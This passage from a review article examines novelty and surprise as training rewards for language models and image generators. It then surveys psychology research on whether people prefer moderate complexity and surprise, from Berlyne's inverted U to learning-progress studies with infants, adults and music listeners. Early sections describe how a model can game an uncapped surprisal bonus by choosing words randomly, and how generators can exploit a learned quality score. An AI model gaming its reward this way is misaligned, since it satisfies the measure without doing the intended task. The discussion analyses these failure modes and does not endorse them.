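A frozen copy also doesn't learn, so any strange phrases the model starts adding will keep scoring as surprising, however often they appear. A hundred strange tokens would be enough to determine the whole score, even though they make up less than half a percent of a long solution. Comparing solutions with one another reduces this problem, because phrases that appear in all of them give none an advantage.

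### Is a model that surprises itself curious?

Dai and colleagues call their method curiosity-driven exploration. They argue that a language model trained on a huge amount of reasoning has an internal sense of which patterns are familiar, and compare this to the way children explore whatever is new to them. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object to this use of the word "curiosity". Schmidhuber, who proposed several of the original curiosity rewards, is a co-author.

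They argue that curiosity is about the world, while this bonus measures only the model's own output. A model can produce many different answers without learning anything about how its environment works. They propose that a curious agent should meet four conditions:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. It improves those predictions using what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much they are likely to improve its predictions.
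4. It keeps what it has learned after the original observations are no longer in its context, the text it can currently read.

For open-ended research, they add that the agent should choose its own questions.

Their example is an agent that investigates a new material. It could generate many different hypotheses, test them in an arbitrary order and record the failures. They would call this random exploration, even though the agent runs experiments and remembers the results. A curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts, then run the experiment that would best distinguish between them.

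There is a good case for the bonus, whatever it is called. Dai and colleagues prove that it boosts unusual correct answers more than familiar ones and penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. The bonus raised scores on a difficult maths competition by about three points. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied output can widen a search and help a model escape a poor strategy, but they object that these benefits don't show that the model is learning about its environment.

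The distinction also helps explain the exploits. For answers of a fixed length, the average surprisal of a model's own output equals the entropy of its choices. The model can therefore raise the uncapped bonus by choosing words more randomly, which makes it its own source of noise. A reward for predicting the environment doesn't have this weakness, because writing strangely doesn't by itself make the environment less predictable. But that reward is vulnerable to noise in the environment, so meeting the four conditions would not solve the noisy-TV problem.

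Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model's predictions can improve as its context grows, so critics might argue that it already learns from its environment when it reads the results of its actions. But the model doesn't usually choose actions for what they would teach it, and the improvement disappears when the text leaves its context. The researchers also concede that some of this learning could happen inside a network where it is hard to detect. In such cases, they claim only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, and they propose tests that could. In one, an agent's predictions about new situations must improve more than those of a control agent that didn't see the same observations.

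### Rewarding a change of belief

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that comes closer to these conditions. It receives a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes a program to test it on the data, and reads the result. The system earns a reward when the result changes the model's estimate of how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

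To measure the model's belief, the system asks it several times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after the test. Suppose it says yes 3 times out of 10 before, and 9 times out of 10 afterwards. The system starts with one imaginary yes and one imaginary no, so that it never treats a small sample as certain. The initial belief is then (1 + 3)/(2 + 10), or 0.33. The final belief combines both sets of answers:

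(1 + 3 + 9)/(2 + 10 + 10) = 0.59

The reward is 1 because the belief has crossed 0.5. If only 6 of the model's answers after the test had been yes, the final belief would have been 0.45 and the reward would have been 0. A search algorithm then spends more time on lines of inquiry that have earned rewards, while still trying others.

The system found 5% to 29% more results that surprised the model than other search methods did, across 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, when each method was limited to 500 hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues also asked experts about more than 500 hypotheses, and 67% of the discoveries that surprised the model surprised the experts too.

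Rewording a hypothesis doesn't earn this reward unless the evidence also changes the model's belief. But the threshold is too low. If the model answers yes 5 times out of 10 before the test and 6 times afterwards, its belief moves from 0.5 to 0.55 and the system receives the full reward, even though a difference of one answer could easily be due to chance. A faulty analysis could also earn the reward by changing the model's belief, since the formula doesn't measure whether the new belief is correct.

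The system also learns less than a curious agent would, as Amayuelas and colleagues define one. It keeps its results in a search tree but doesn't update the language model, and people still choose the datasets. Even so, Amayuelas and colleagues describe it as the closest of their examples to choosing its own questions.

### Images that fool the judge

Image generators can exploit a learned quality score as well as a diversity bonus. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed this with an evolutionary algorithm that selected images for high scores from an image classifier. It kept the best image for each of many categories, which encouraged variety. The classifier was more than 99% confident that some of the images showed things such as a robin or a cheetah, but people saw only static or abstract patterns.

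*GARDO* (2025) addresses a similar risk in modern image generators. The generator produces a group of images for each prompt, and a vision network measures each image's distance from the most similar other image in the group. If an image scores above average for quality, the method multiplies its training signal by this distance. It leaves the signal unchanged for images that score below average.

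For example, two images with a training signal of 1 and distances of 0.1 and 0.6 would get new signals of 0.1 and 0.6. A distorted image with a signal of −1 would stay at −1 even if it looked like nothing else in the group, so the generator can't gain by making images that are unusual but bad.

This works only if bad images get low quality scores. If a distorted image gets a high score, as the fooling images did, training reinforces it more strongly because it looks unusual. To prevent this, *GARDO* relies on a separate limit on how far the generator can move from a reference model.

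### Do experts find novel text creative?

Even text that is new and grammatical may not be what the designer wanted. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested n-gram novelty, which measures how rarely a text's word sequences occur in a large collection of other texts. They measured it against the trillions of tokens used to train two open language models.

In the study, 26 professional writers judged expressions in short passages of fiction. Half of the passages in the main study came from *The New Yorker*, and the two models wrote the other half. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it original and thought it made sense both on its own and in context. The study collected 8,618 judgements, including some from a smaller test of GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

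The odds that a writer would judge an expression creative nearly doubled with each increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty. But for the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, writers still judged the expression not creative about 91% of the time. This partly reflects how rare creative expressions are, since the writers rated only about 7% of all the expressions they assessed as original. A reward for n-gram novelty would still mostly reward text that experts don't consider creative.

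A reward for n-gram novelty would also fail to reward some good writing. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One writer praised "Even when you're here, you're not here", a line made of very common words, for showing a character's emotional distance from his partner.

For the two open models, more novel expressions were also less likely to fit their context. Each standard deviation of n-gram novelty lowered the odds of a good fit by about 16% for the smaller model and 38% for the larger one. The human writing showed no such effect. The newer models had similar lapses. For example, GPT-5 described blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a highly novel phrase that the writers judged out of place.

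Language models may measure novelty better than word counts do. Saakyan and colleagues found that a language model's novelty ratings matched expert preferences on a separate dataset more closely than n-gram novelty did. But the models they tested had particular difficulty recognising expressions that didn't fit their context. A generator rewarded for high ratings from such a model might learn to write more lines like the one about the chairs.

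## Do people prefer a moderate amount of surprise?

Most of the rewards described so far keep growing as observations become more novel or less predictable, unless the designer subtracts a noise floor or adds a cap. Human enjoyment may have a built-in cap. Psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century that people like stimulation up to a middle level and then like it less, so a graph of liking against stimulation looks like an upside-down U. Many experiments have found this pattern, but many others have found a straight line, and the result often depends on which question the experimenter asks.

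### Reward minus aversion

The best-known version of the idea comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who wanted to explain with a few principles why people and animals explore, why they seek information, and why people look at paintings and listen to music. Nadal Roberts (2007), in *Complexity and Aesthetic Preference for Diverse Visual Stimuli*, traces the theory from Berlyne's *Conflict, Arousal and Curiosity* (1960) to *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971). Its central quantity is arousal potential, the power of a stimulus to excite whoever perceives it. Three groups of properties raise it:

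- psychophysical properties, such as brightness and the saturation of colours
- ecological properties, meaning associations with things that matter biologically, such as food
- collative properties, such as novelty, surprise, complexity and ambiguity

Collative properties depend on a comparison, either with what the person has met before (novelty) or with what the person expected (surprise). Berlyne thought these properties had the most power to excite. In a 1970 paper, he linked perceived complexity to how many elements a pattern has, how much they differ, and how irregular their shapes and arrangement are.

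The 1971 book attributes liking to separate systems in the brain. A reward system responds to small increases in arousal. An aversion system has a higher threshold, so it does nothing at first, but it can eventually outweigh the reward system. The pleasure or displeasure that results is the difference between the two. Berlyne drew them as curves on a graph, and one way to write their difference is

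liking = R · S(x − a) − A · S(x − b), with b greater than a

Here x is the arousal potential and S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. R and A are the maximum strengths of reward and aversion, and a and b are the values of x at which each reaches half its maximum. The table uses R = 1, A = 1.5, a = 2 and b = 6.

| Arousal potential | Reward | Aversion | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
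| 0 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.32 | −0.32 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.47 | −0.47 |

Liking peaks just below 4 and turns into dislike at about 6.7. Neither the reward curve nor the aversion curve has a peak, so the peak in liking arises entirely because aversion starts later. If A were equal to R, liking would fall towards zero but never below it. Psychologists call the result the Wundt curve, after Wilhelm Wundt, who had proposed a similar curve for simple sensations such as the brightness of a light.

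According to the theory, arousal from all sources also adds up, so more from one source should lower the best level of the others. If a loud noise already contributes 2 units in the example, the best picture adds a little under 2 units instead of a little under 4.

Berlyne also described a third system, which produces pleasure by inhibiting the aversion system. Relief also matters in his account of curiosity, in which a puzzling picture raises arousal and looking at it longer is rewarding because arousal falls again.

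Most experiments on the theory vary complexity, for example by giving a shape more corners. They are evidence about surprise only to the extent that complexity is a good proxy for it.

### Polygons and checkerboards

In 1964, Munsinger and Kessen asked 136 people to rate random, asymmetrical polygons with between 3 and 40 turns. Liking rose between 5 and about 10 turns, then fell until about 20. But people liked shapes with 3 or 4 turns better than shapes with 5, and liking rose again beyond 20.

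Munsinger and Kessen attributed both exceptions to meaning, and ran further experiments to check. People easily recognise shapes with three or four sides as triangles and quadrilaterals. Shapes with 25 or more turns reminded people of more things than shapes in the middle of the range did. These explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory flexible, because the most intricate shapes now count as less complex if they look like something.

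Vitz's two 1966 experiments gave a cleaner result. He asked participants, 56 in the first and 48 in the second, to rank randomly generated patterns and to choose between pairs of them. On average, they preferred patterns in the middle of the range. About 60% of participants showed this preference individually, and the rest had other preferences.

Nicki (1972) measured complexity exactly, using checkerboards whose squares were black or white at random. The boards were 2 by 2, 6 by 6 or 30 by 30, so they contained 4, 36 or 900 bits of information. When 120 students chose what to look at, those offered the 36-bit boards preferred them to the 4-bit or 900-bit boards. A 900-bit board is practically a frame of static, so an agent rewarded for surprisal would choose it every time.

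Other parts of the study fit the theory less well. Half of the students heard white noise through earphones, which should have pushed them towards simpler boards if arousal from different sources adds up. The noise had no noticeable effect, although Nicki suspected a fault in the design. He then recorded the brain activity of 60 people, and the sign of arousal he was looking for was strongest for the 36-bit boards. Under Berlyne's theory, arousal should keep rising with complexity. If Nicki's recordings are right, people might prefer whatever arouses them most, and they would need no aversion system to avoid the 900-bit boards.

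Arousal also turned out not to be a single quantity. Nadal Roberts explains that bodily measures researchers once treated as interchangeable often don't rise and fall together. The early experiments therefore support the shape of the curve better than they support Berlyne's explanation of it.

### Martindale's seven experiments

In 1990, Martindale et al. published seven experiments testing three of Berlyne's predictions: that preference follows an inverted U, that the sources of arousal add together, and that collative properties such as complexity predict preference best.

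The first experiment seemed to confirm that preference peaks at moderate complexity. Thirty-three men rated polygons with 5, 8, 10, 13 or 20 turns, in 14 sizes, and liked those with 10 turns best. Size made no noticeable difference, though by Berlyne's theory it should also have contributed to arousal. A second experiment repeated the test with a wider range of sizes and numbers of turns. This time the peak disappeared, and preference followed a straight line. Complexity accounted for 15.8% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 10.7% in the second.

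For the third experiment, 40 women also rated how meaningful each polygon was. Meaningfulness predicted liking better than complexity did, and the same was true for other polygons, drawings and representational paintings. Martindale et al. concluded that the number of turns had mattered mainly because it affected how easily people could see something in the shape. When the materials included both abstract and representational paintings, complexity became the better predictor, but liking still did not peak at moderate complexity.

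### Beauty, pleasantness and liking

Some of the disagreement may come from treating different judgements as the same. In *Berlyne Revisited*, Marin, Lampatz and colleagues (2016) played 92 fifteen-second excerpts of nineteenth-century piano music to 77 women with little or no musical training. All of them rated every excerpt for familiarity, complexity and arousal on seven-point scales. One group also rated how beautiful the excerpts were, another how pleasant the emotional experience was, and a third how much they liked them. The researchers then compared the excerpts' average ratings.

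In a companion experiment, 206 women looked at pictures for five seconds each. Some saw photographs of everyday scenes, some saw the same photographs turned into cartoons, and some saw paintings. Each woman again made only one of the three judgements. The table gives the rank correlation between complexity and each judgement after the researchers controlled for familiarity. Rank correlations run from −1 to 1, and here they are positive when more complex works receive higher ratings.

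| Judgement | Piano music | Paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | Inverted U | 0.26 |
| Pleasantness | −0.26 | −0.16 |
| Liking | 0.29 | 0.02 |

For the paintings, none of the three judgements peaked at moderate complexity, and the correlations of complexity with pleasantness and liking could easily be due to chance. For the photographs and cartoons, complexity had no reliable relation to any of the judgements.

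Only the beauty of the music followed Berlyne's curve, and the hump was shallow. If c is an excerpt's complexity, the fitted curve is

beauty = 0.9 + 1.58c − 0.18c²

The curve peaks at a complexity of about 4.4 (1.58/(2 × 0.18)), where the predicted beauty is also about 4.4. An unusually simple excerpt with a complexity of 2.6 and an unusually complex one with 6.1 would both have a predicted beauty of about 3.8. The curve accounts for 11% of the variation in beauty.

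Familiarity mattered much more. Its correlation was 0.53 with beauty, 0.64 with pleasantness and 0.75 with liking. Complexity seemed to have almost no effect on liking until the researchers controlled for familiarity. The more complex excerpts tended to be less familiar, which apparently offset the extra liking due to their complexity.

The first step in Berlyne's theory, that complexity raises arousal, was well supported. Complexity and arousal had a correlation of about 0.85 for music, although the correlation was much weaker for pictures.

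Each group made only one kind of judgement, so some of the differences between the judgements may come from differences between the groups. Compared with the other two groups, the group that rated the music's beauty reported that music played a larger role in their lives and that they listened to less classical music.

The kind of complexity matters as well. *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation* (Van Geert and Wagemans, 2018) describes an earlier study by Nadal and colleagues that separated three kinds. Appreciation rose steadily with the number and variety of elements, but followed an inverted U for asymmetry and roughly an upright U for disorganisation. These preliminary results suggest that two experimenters who both vary "complexity" could correctly report opposite curves. People's tastes for the different kinds may also be unrelated. When Rump tested 111 people in 1968, those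 who preferred asymmetrical figures did not necessarily prefer figures with many elements.

### When the average describes nobody

Even a clear peak in the middle of the average ratings does not show that individuals prefer the middle. Suppose half of a group likes complexity and the other half dislikes it, and they rate five patterns as follows.

| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
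| People who like complexity | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| People who dislike it | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 4.75 | 5 | 4.75 | 4 |

The average rating peaks at the middle pattern, even though it is nobody's favourite, because each half's ratings drop most steeply at the end of the range it dislikes. If both sets of ratings were straight lines, the average would be too.

In *Liking versus Complexity* (Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier, 2016), thirty people rated computer-generated grey images. Their average liking formed an inverted U as the images became more complex. But when a program grouped the participants by their ratings, it separated people whose liking fell with complexity from people whose liking rose.

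A sorting program will find groups in almost any data, so it matters that the result appeared again. *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music* reports two groups with opposite preferences among more than 300 people who rated songs. Younger people were more likely to prefer complex songs, and older people simple ones. Men were more often in the group that liked complexity, while women were split almost evenly.

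Some people prefer moderately intricate patterns. In studies of fractals, patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales, researchers measure intricacy with a number between 1 and 2. On average, people prefer values of about 1.3 to 1.5. According to Van Geert and Wagemans, these studies contain subgroups whose preference peaks at a middle value (an inverted U), as well as subgroups whose preference only rises or only falls as intricacy increases.

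The peak can also differ between people. *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* (2023) compared ratings of a plain octave and of chords with low, medium and high complexity. In both groups, average ratings rose and then fell as complexity increased. Non-musicians liked the low-complexity chords best, while musicians liked low and medium complexity about equally. Training may have moved the peak, or people who enjoy more complex chords may be more likely to take up music.

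This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to copy the curve. In the example above, a generator that always produced the middle pattern would get a 5 from everyone, while one that adjusted to each person could get a 6.

### How the materials and the test shape the result

An experiment can show only the part of a curve that its materials cover. Under the formula for Berlyne's theory above, liking would only rise across materials with an arousal potential between 0 and 3, and only fall across materials between 4 and 10. Either result would be consistent with a hump-shaped curve.

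Several researchers who found no peak in preference at moderate complexity have suggested that their stimuli covered too little of the range. Krupinski and Locher (1988) made abstract paintings less complex by altering them to be symmetrical. People rated the unaltered versions highest and those with two axes of symmetry lowest. Krupinski and Locher took this steady rise in ratings with complexity as support for Berlyne, arguing that their paintings covered only the lower half of the range. When Stamps (2002) found no peak in ratings of rows of houses, he suggested that more varied rows might produce one. Nadal Roberts cites these cases along with a warning from the psychologist Neiss that the theory can be refuted in principle but has become immune to refutation in practice.

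The largest count of evidence in favour of the inverted-U curve is Chmiel and Schubert's (2017) *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, which sorted 57 studies from 115 years of research. It classed 50 as compatible with the curve, five as mixed and two as incompatible. But its model divides the curve into segments, and a study can count as compatible if its results fit only one of them.

In their own experiment, *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert had 94 people listen to five pieces of music ten times each over three weeks. Preference formed an inverted U with complexity and with how unusual the music seemed. It rose in a straight line with familiarity, which they also considered consistent with the curve or a segment of it. The figure of 50 out of 57 therefore means that few studies of music contradict the curve, not that 50 found a peak.

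The curve seems to flatten out at the far end of the range. In *Emptying rooms*, Chmiel and Schubert reviewed the few studies that had used extremely complex or unusual music. Ratings suggested that preference stayed near the minimum however often people heard the music.

The choice of statistical test can hide a hump or create one. A correlation measures only whether liking tends to rise or fall overall, so a perfectly symmetrical hump gives a correlation of zero. Researchers who look for a hump usually fit a quadratic curve, as Marin and colleagues did for the beauty of the music, but this can show a hump that isn't there. Suppose average liking at complexity levels 1 to 5 is 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 4.75. Liking rises at every step, though by less each time. The best-fitting quadratic curve still peaks at a complexity of about 4.6 and then turns down, because a quadratic curve cannot level off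 without turning.

A stricter test would check separately that liking rises below the supposed peak and falls above it. The piano study's peak is at least well inside the range of its excerpts, so it is probably not an artefact of this kind. But the researchers removed four excerpts with very low beauty ratings before they fitted the curve. The real hump is steeper than the published one if those excerpts were extremely simple or complex, and flatter if they were moderately complex.

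### Rival explanations of liking

A rival theory, proposed by Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), doesn't need an aversion system. It holds that people like things that are easy to process, and psychologists call this ease processing fluency. The theory explains the appeal of symmetry and of familiar things, and it fits the strong effect of familiarity in the piano study. Since complex things take more effort to process, the simplest version of the theory predicts that liking falls steadily as complexity rises. The pleasantness of the piano music followed this pattern.

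*Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (2024) describes the predicted fall in liking as complexity increases as an occasional finding, with other studies finding a rise or an inverted U. People also get a lot of pleasure from ambiguous pictures and visually difficult art, whereas if ease were all that mattered, they would most enjoy looking at a blank wall.

*Less is more* (2025) mainly finds that people like images less when the visual system uses more energy to process them. A blank wall takes very little energy to process but provides almost no stimulation, so the paper proposes that liking reflects the benefit of stimulation minus the energy used. This again subtracts one rising quantity from another, with energy in place of aversion. The paper presents the idea as a possible mechanism and acknowledges that nobody yet understands what produces the hump.

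*A Fisher Information Theory of Aesthetic Preference for Complexity* (2024) similarly combines a liking for information with the brain's limited capacity to process it, and calls the inverted U ubiquitous. *Aesthetic evaluation and the perceived properties of Chinese characters* (2025) is more cautious, noting that some studies find preference peaks at intermediate complexity while others find that people simply prefer what looks complex. The second description is closer to the experiments above.

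Martindale proposed instead that people prefer typical members of a category, an idea called prototypicality. In his theory, the mind is a network of units that stand for features and concepts. Typical examples activate stronger units, and more activation means more pleasure. In a 1988 study, women rated how much they liked 171 words. Typicality accounted for 43% of the variation in their ratings after the researchers controlled for word frequency. Word frequency accounted for 8.1% after they controlled for typicality, and there was no sign of an inverted U.

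Critics found several weaknesses in this work. Boselie objected that a correlation cannot show that typicality causes liking, since people may also judge the things they like to be more typical. It is also unclear which category should be used to judge typicality, since a cubist portrait can be a typical cubist painting but show a very untypical face. North and Hargreaves suspected that Martindale's materials had varied more in typicality than in complexity, which would make typicality look more important than it is.

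In 2003, Hekkert, Snelders and van Wieringen found that people most liked objects that were novel but still typical of their kind, such as a kettle with an original shape that anyone would recognise as a kettle. Similarly, the professional writers who judged expressions in fiction looked for originality that made sense. Both results suggest that a limit on novelty might work better if it kept the output within its category rather than at a middle level of strangeness.

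### Interest and pleasure

Interest is the judgement that matters most for exploration, and it often differs from liking. In a 1963 experiment, Berlyne showed people simple and complex patterns. They rated the complex ones more interesting and the simple ones more pleasing. When other people chose which of two patterns to see again, they mostly picked the complex one, especially if they had seen the pair for only a second or less.

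Berlyne explained this by distinguishing two reasons to look at something. One is to answer questions that a short glimpse left open, which he called specific exploration. The other is to find an agreeable level of stimulation, from any source, once curiosity has been satisfied. He called this diversive exploration. The preference for a middle level belongs to diversive exploration, and Berlyne believed that most enjoyment of art did too.

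Later experiments with paintings mostly agree. Wohlwill (1968) let 28 people press a button to see landscapes and abstract paintings for half a second at a time. The number of presses rose steadily with complexity, but ratings of liking rose and then fell somewhat. Saklofske (1975) let 60 women look at portraits for as long as they wished. Interest again rose with complexity, but liking and pleasingness were highest for portraits of medium complexity. The women also looked longest at these portraits, as Berlyne would have predicted for people with enough time to satisfy their curiosity.

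Interest also falls past some level of complexity, at least for random shapes. Day (1967) used polygons with up to 160 sides. People kept rating shapes with more sides as more complex, but their interest peaked at 28 sides and then gradually declined.

The curve is therefore best supported as a rough description of how much people, on average, like pictures and music when looking or listening has no consequences. It does not identify a level of complexity that suits everyone, and it is a poor guide to what people want to investigate, since they often choose to look again at things they don't find especially pleasing. An agent built to seek out whatever people find most pleasant might ignore a puzzle that a curious person would look at again.

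## Is the preferred level of surprise the level people can learn from?

People may prefer a middle level of surprise because they enjoy learning. They have nothing left to learn from something completely predictable and can't learn to predict something completely random, so they learn fastest somewhere in between. If learning is rewarding, people should prefer that middle level even without an aversion system like the one Berlyne proposed.

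A simple formula shows how this could produce a peak. Suppose a puzzle of difficulty d has d units to teach, and a person with skill s has a probability of 1 − d/s of learning them. The expected amount learned is

d · (1 − d/s)

The amount learned is zero for a trivial puzzle (difficulty d = 0) and for one at the limit of the person's skill s (d = s). It is largest halfway between, at d = s/2. Someone with a skill of 4 learns most from a puzzle of difficulty 2, and someone with a skill of 8 learns most from one of difficulty 4.

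The preferred level should therefore rise as people improve. Moderate surprise alone should also not be enough to hold their interest. They should soon get bored with coin tosses, for example, because they can't get better at predicting them.

### Interest as compression

Schmidhuber's version of the idea measures learning in bits. A listener who recognises a pattern in a song can remember it in fewer bits, just as a computer can store a repetitive file in less space. In this invented example, a listener hears three pieces of music four times each. The table shows how many bits are needed to store each piece.

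| Hearing | Well-known tune | Random notes | New song | Bits saved on the new song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| 4 | 100 | 1,000 | 350 | 50 |

Schmidhuber equates beauty with a short description and interest with how fast the description gets shorter. The well-known tune is the most beautiful of the three pieces but is no longer interesting. The new song is at first no more beautiful than the random notes. It becomes more beautiful with each hearing, and less interesting as each hearing shortens its description by less.

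Schmidhuber disagrees with earlier theorists who looked for an ideal ratio of expected to unexpected information in a work of art. He argues that no such ratio exists, because the savings depend on what the listener already knows and how they learn. His example is Schoenberg's twelve-tone music, which tends to appeal more to people who have studied its rules.

Schmidhuber also suggested an experiment in which people would learn to predict sequences of events and report how rewarding they found it. This would test whether the reward is greatest when their predictions are improving fastest. The studies below mostly use less direct measures, such as where people look, what they choose or what they like.

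### Infants and hidden toys

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven to eight months animations of a toy in a box. A screen in front of the toy repeatedly rose and fell. The toy was always there the first time. After that, it appeared with a probability that was fixed within each animation but ranged from 0 to 1 across 42 animations. Each animation normally continued until the infant looked away for one second.

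The researchers estimated how surprising each event was with a model that counts past events. It starts with one imaginary appearance and one imaginary absence. If the toy has appeared k times in n reveals, the probability that it will appear next is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten appearances in a row, another appearance has a probability of 11/12 and a surprisal of 0.13 bits. An empty box has a probability of 1/12 and a surprisal of 3.58 bits.

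Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely at about 1.25 bits of surprisal, a probability of 42%. The effect was small and barely statistically significant. An event one standard deviation above or below the average surprisal was only about 5% more likely to make an infant look away. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes. They were least likely to look away from events with a probability of 43%, as calculated by a model that took into account which toy had appeared just before.

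These results support a preference for moderate surprise, but they don't show that infants were seeking to learn. In the first experiment, infants could learn only how often each toy appeared. Even after an infant has learned the odds, a toy that appears half of the time has a surprisal of about 1 bit per reveal, close to the 1.25 bits that infants preferred. An infant who simply preferred that level of surprise could therefore keep watching with nothing left to learn. Kidd and colleagues leave open whether the preference helps infants learn.

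Some evidence suggests that the preferred level of surprise rises with ability, as the learning account predicts. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* (2026) cites several studies in which older infants preferred more complex pictures than younger ones did, although this might be partly because younger infants see less sharply. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* (2022) reports a similar change as people become familiar with patterns. Musicians' liking for more complex chords also fits the account but may partly reflect personality, since *Music and awe* (2026) notes that the musicians who preferred such chords were more open to new experiences.

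### Choosing what to practise

A better test of the learning account includes something that nobody can learn. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, had 382 adults guess which of two foods cartoon monsters liked. There were four families of monsters:

- Easy: the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, which determined the answer.
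- Medium: they differed in two features, but only one mattered.
- Hard: the answer depended on a combination of two features.
- Random: the computer picked the favourite food by chance every time.

After 15 practice guesses with each family, participants made 250 more, choosing the family each time. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end. The rest could choose whatever they liked. The table shows how the two groups divided their guesses.

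| Family | Told to learn for a test | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Medium | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Hard | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people who were trying to learn spent the most time on the family they couldn't learn. They had reason to, because they expected a test on it and nobody had told them it was random. They also learned more overall, with 88 of 196 mastering all three learnable families, compared with 52 of 186 in the other group.

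To work out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a model to each person's guesses:

appeal of a family = w₁ · success rate + w₂ · change in success rate

Both quantities come from the person's last 15 guesses about that family. A negative w₁ means the person prefers families they often get wrong, and a positive w₂ means they prefer families they are getting better at. For more than 70% of participants in each group, the model with both terms fitted better than a model with only one.

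Sensitivity to improvement seemed to keep people away from the random family. Participants guided mainly by a low success rate chose that family more and more after about 80 guesses, and 35% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 64% of participants guided mainly by improvement.

These categories are based on people's own choices, so the difference doesn't prove that following improvement made them learn more. Good learners also have more improvement to follow. Fifteen guesses also give only a rough measure of improvement. Someone guessing at random who gets 3 of the first 7 right and 5 of the next 8 will appear to have improved by about 20 percentage points.

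Two later studies with different games support the main finding. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), adults tended to stay with a sequence of events while they were getting better at predicting it. When they switched, they favoured sequences that looked new and that they expected to make progress on. In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding on a touchscreen. The children also preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more progress, and those who cared more about progress learned better.

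### The same surprise can please or displease

Studies of music can separate a listener's uncertainty before a chord from their surprise when they hear it. These studies measure uncertainty as the entropy of the listener's predictions and surprise as the surprisal of the chord.

Suppose one passage leads a listener to expect a particular chord with probability 15/16 and a different chord with probability 1/16. The listener's uncertainty is only 0.34 bits, and the unlikely chord would have a surprisal of 4 bits. In a vaguer passage, the likeliest chord has probability 1/4, and twelve others have probability 1/16 each. The uncertainty is now 3.5 bits, but any of those twelve chords would still have a surprisal of 4 bits.

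*Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (Cheung et al., 2019) used a machine-learning model to estimate both quantities for 80,000 chords from American pop hits. Listeners gave high pleasure ratings to surprising chords when they had been fairly certain what would come next, and to unsurprising chords when they had been uncertain. If the example follows this pattern, the listener would enjoy the 4-bit chord in the first passage but would prefer the most likely chord, which has a surprisal of 2 bits, in the less predictable passage.

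This may explain why surprising moments in three pieces of music made listeners more aroused but could make the experience either more or less pleasant, as *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness* (2019) reports. A limit on surprisal alone would treat both kinds of surprise the same.

The result may also explain some of the older experiments on complexity. *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* (2025) describes the pleasure ratings as a saddle-shaped surface, with high ratings at two opposite corners. Uncertainty and surprise increase together along the diagonal between the other two corners, and pleasure rises and then falls. More complex music usually has more of both, so an experimenter who varies only complexity will move roughly along this diagonal and find that pleasure follows an inverted U.

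*Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music* (Gold, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) tested whole melodies instead of single chords. Forty-three people rated how much they liked 55 unaccompanied excerpts, each about 30 seconds long. A model trained on 903 folk songs and Bach chorale melodies estimated the average surprise and uncertainty of each excerpt. The researchers left out ratings of excerpts the listener recognised.

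Liking followed an inverted U for both surprise and uncertainty. The curve for surprise bent downwards for 31 of the 43 listeners. But a model with a curve for surprise explained only slightly more of the variation in ratings than one with a straight line (26.3% versus 25.3%). Both figures include variation explained by differences between listeners.

The evidence that the best level of surprise depended on uncertainty was weaker (p = 0.06). When a melody was uncertain, listeners preferred low surprise to medium surprise. When it was more certain, they liked the two about equally. They liked high surprise least in both cases, so the experiment did not reproduce Cheung and colleagues' finding that very surprising chords can be pleasurable. Averaging surprise over 30 seconds may have hidden this effect, because a melody with one delightful surprise can still have low average surprise.

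*Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences* (Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés, 2025), a larger study, found the opposite relationship. Two large groups of people chose between melodies that differed in surprise and uncertainty. Preference again peaked at a middle level of surprise, but people favoured smaller surprises in melodies with low uncertainty and larger ones in melodies with high uncertainty.

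Both teams interpret their results as support for the learning account. Gold and colleagues argue that when uncertainty is high, predictable notes help a listener reduce it. Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés argue that their pattern is what a brain that learns by prediction should prefer. An account that can fit opposite results gets little support from either. To get a real prediction from it, researchers would have to specify in advance how much a listener learns from each melody.

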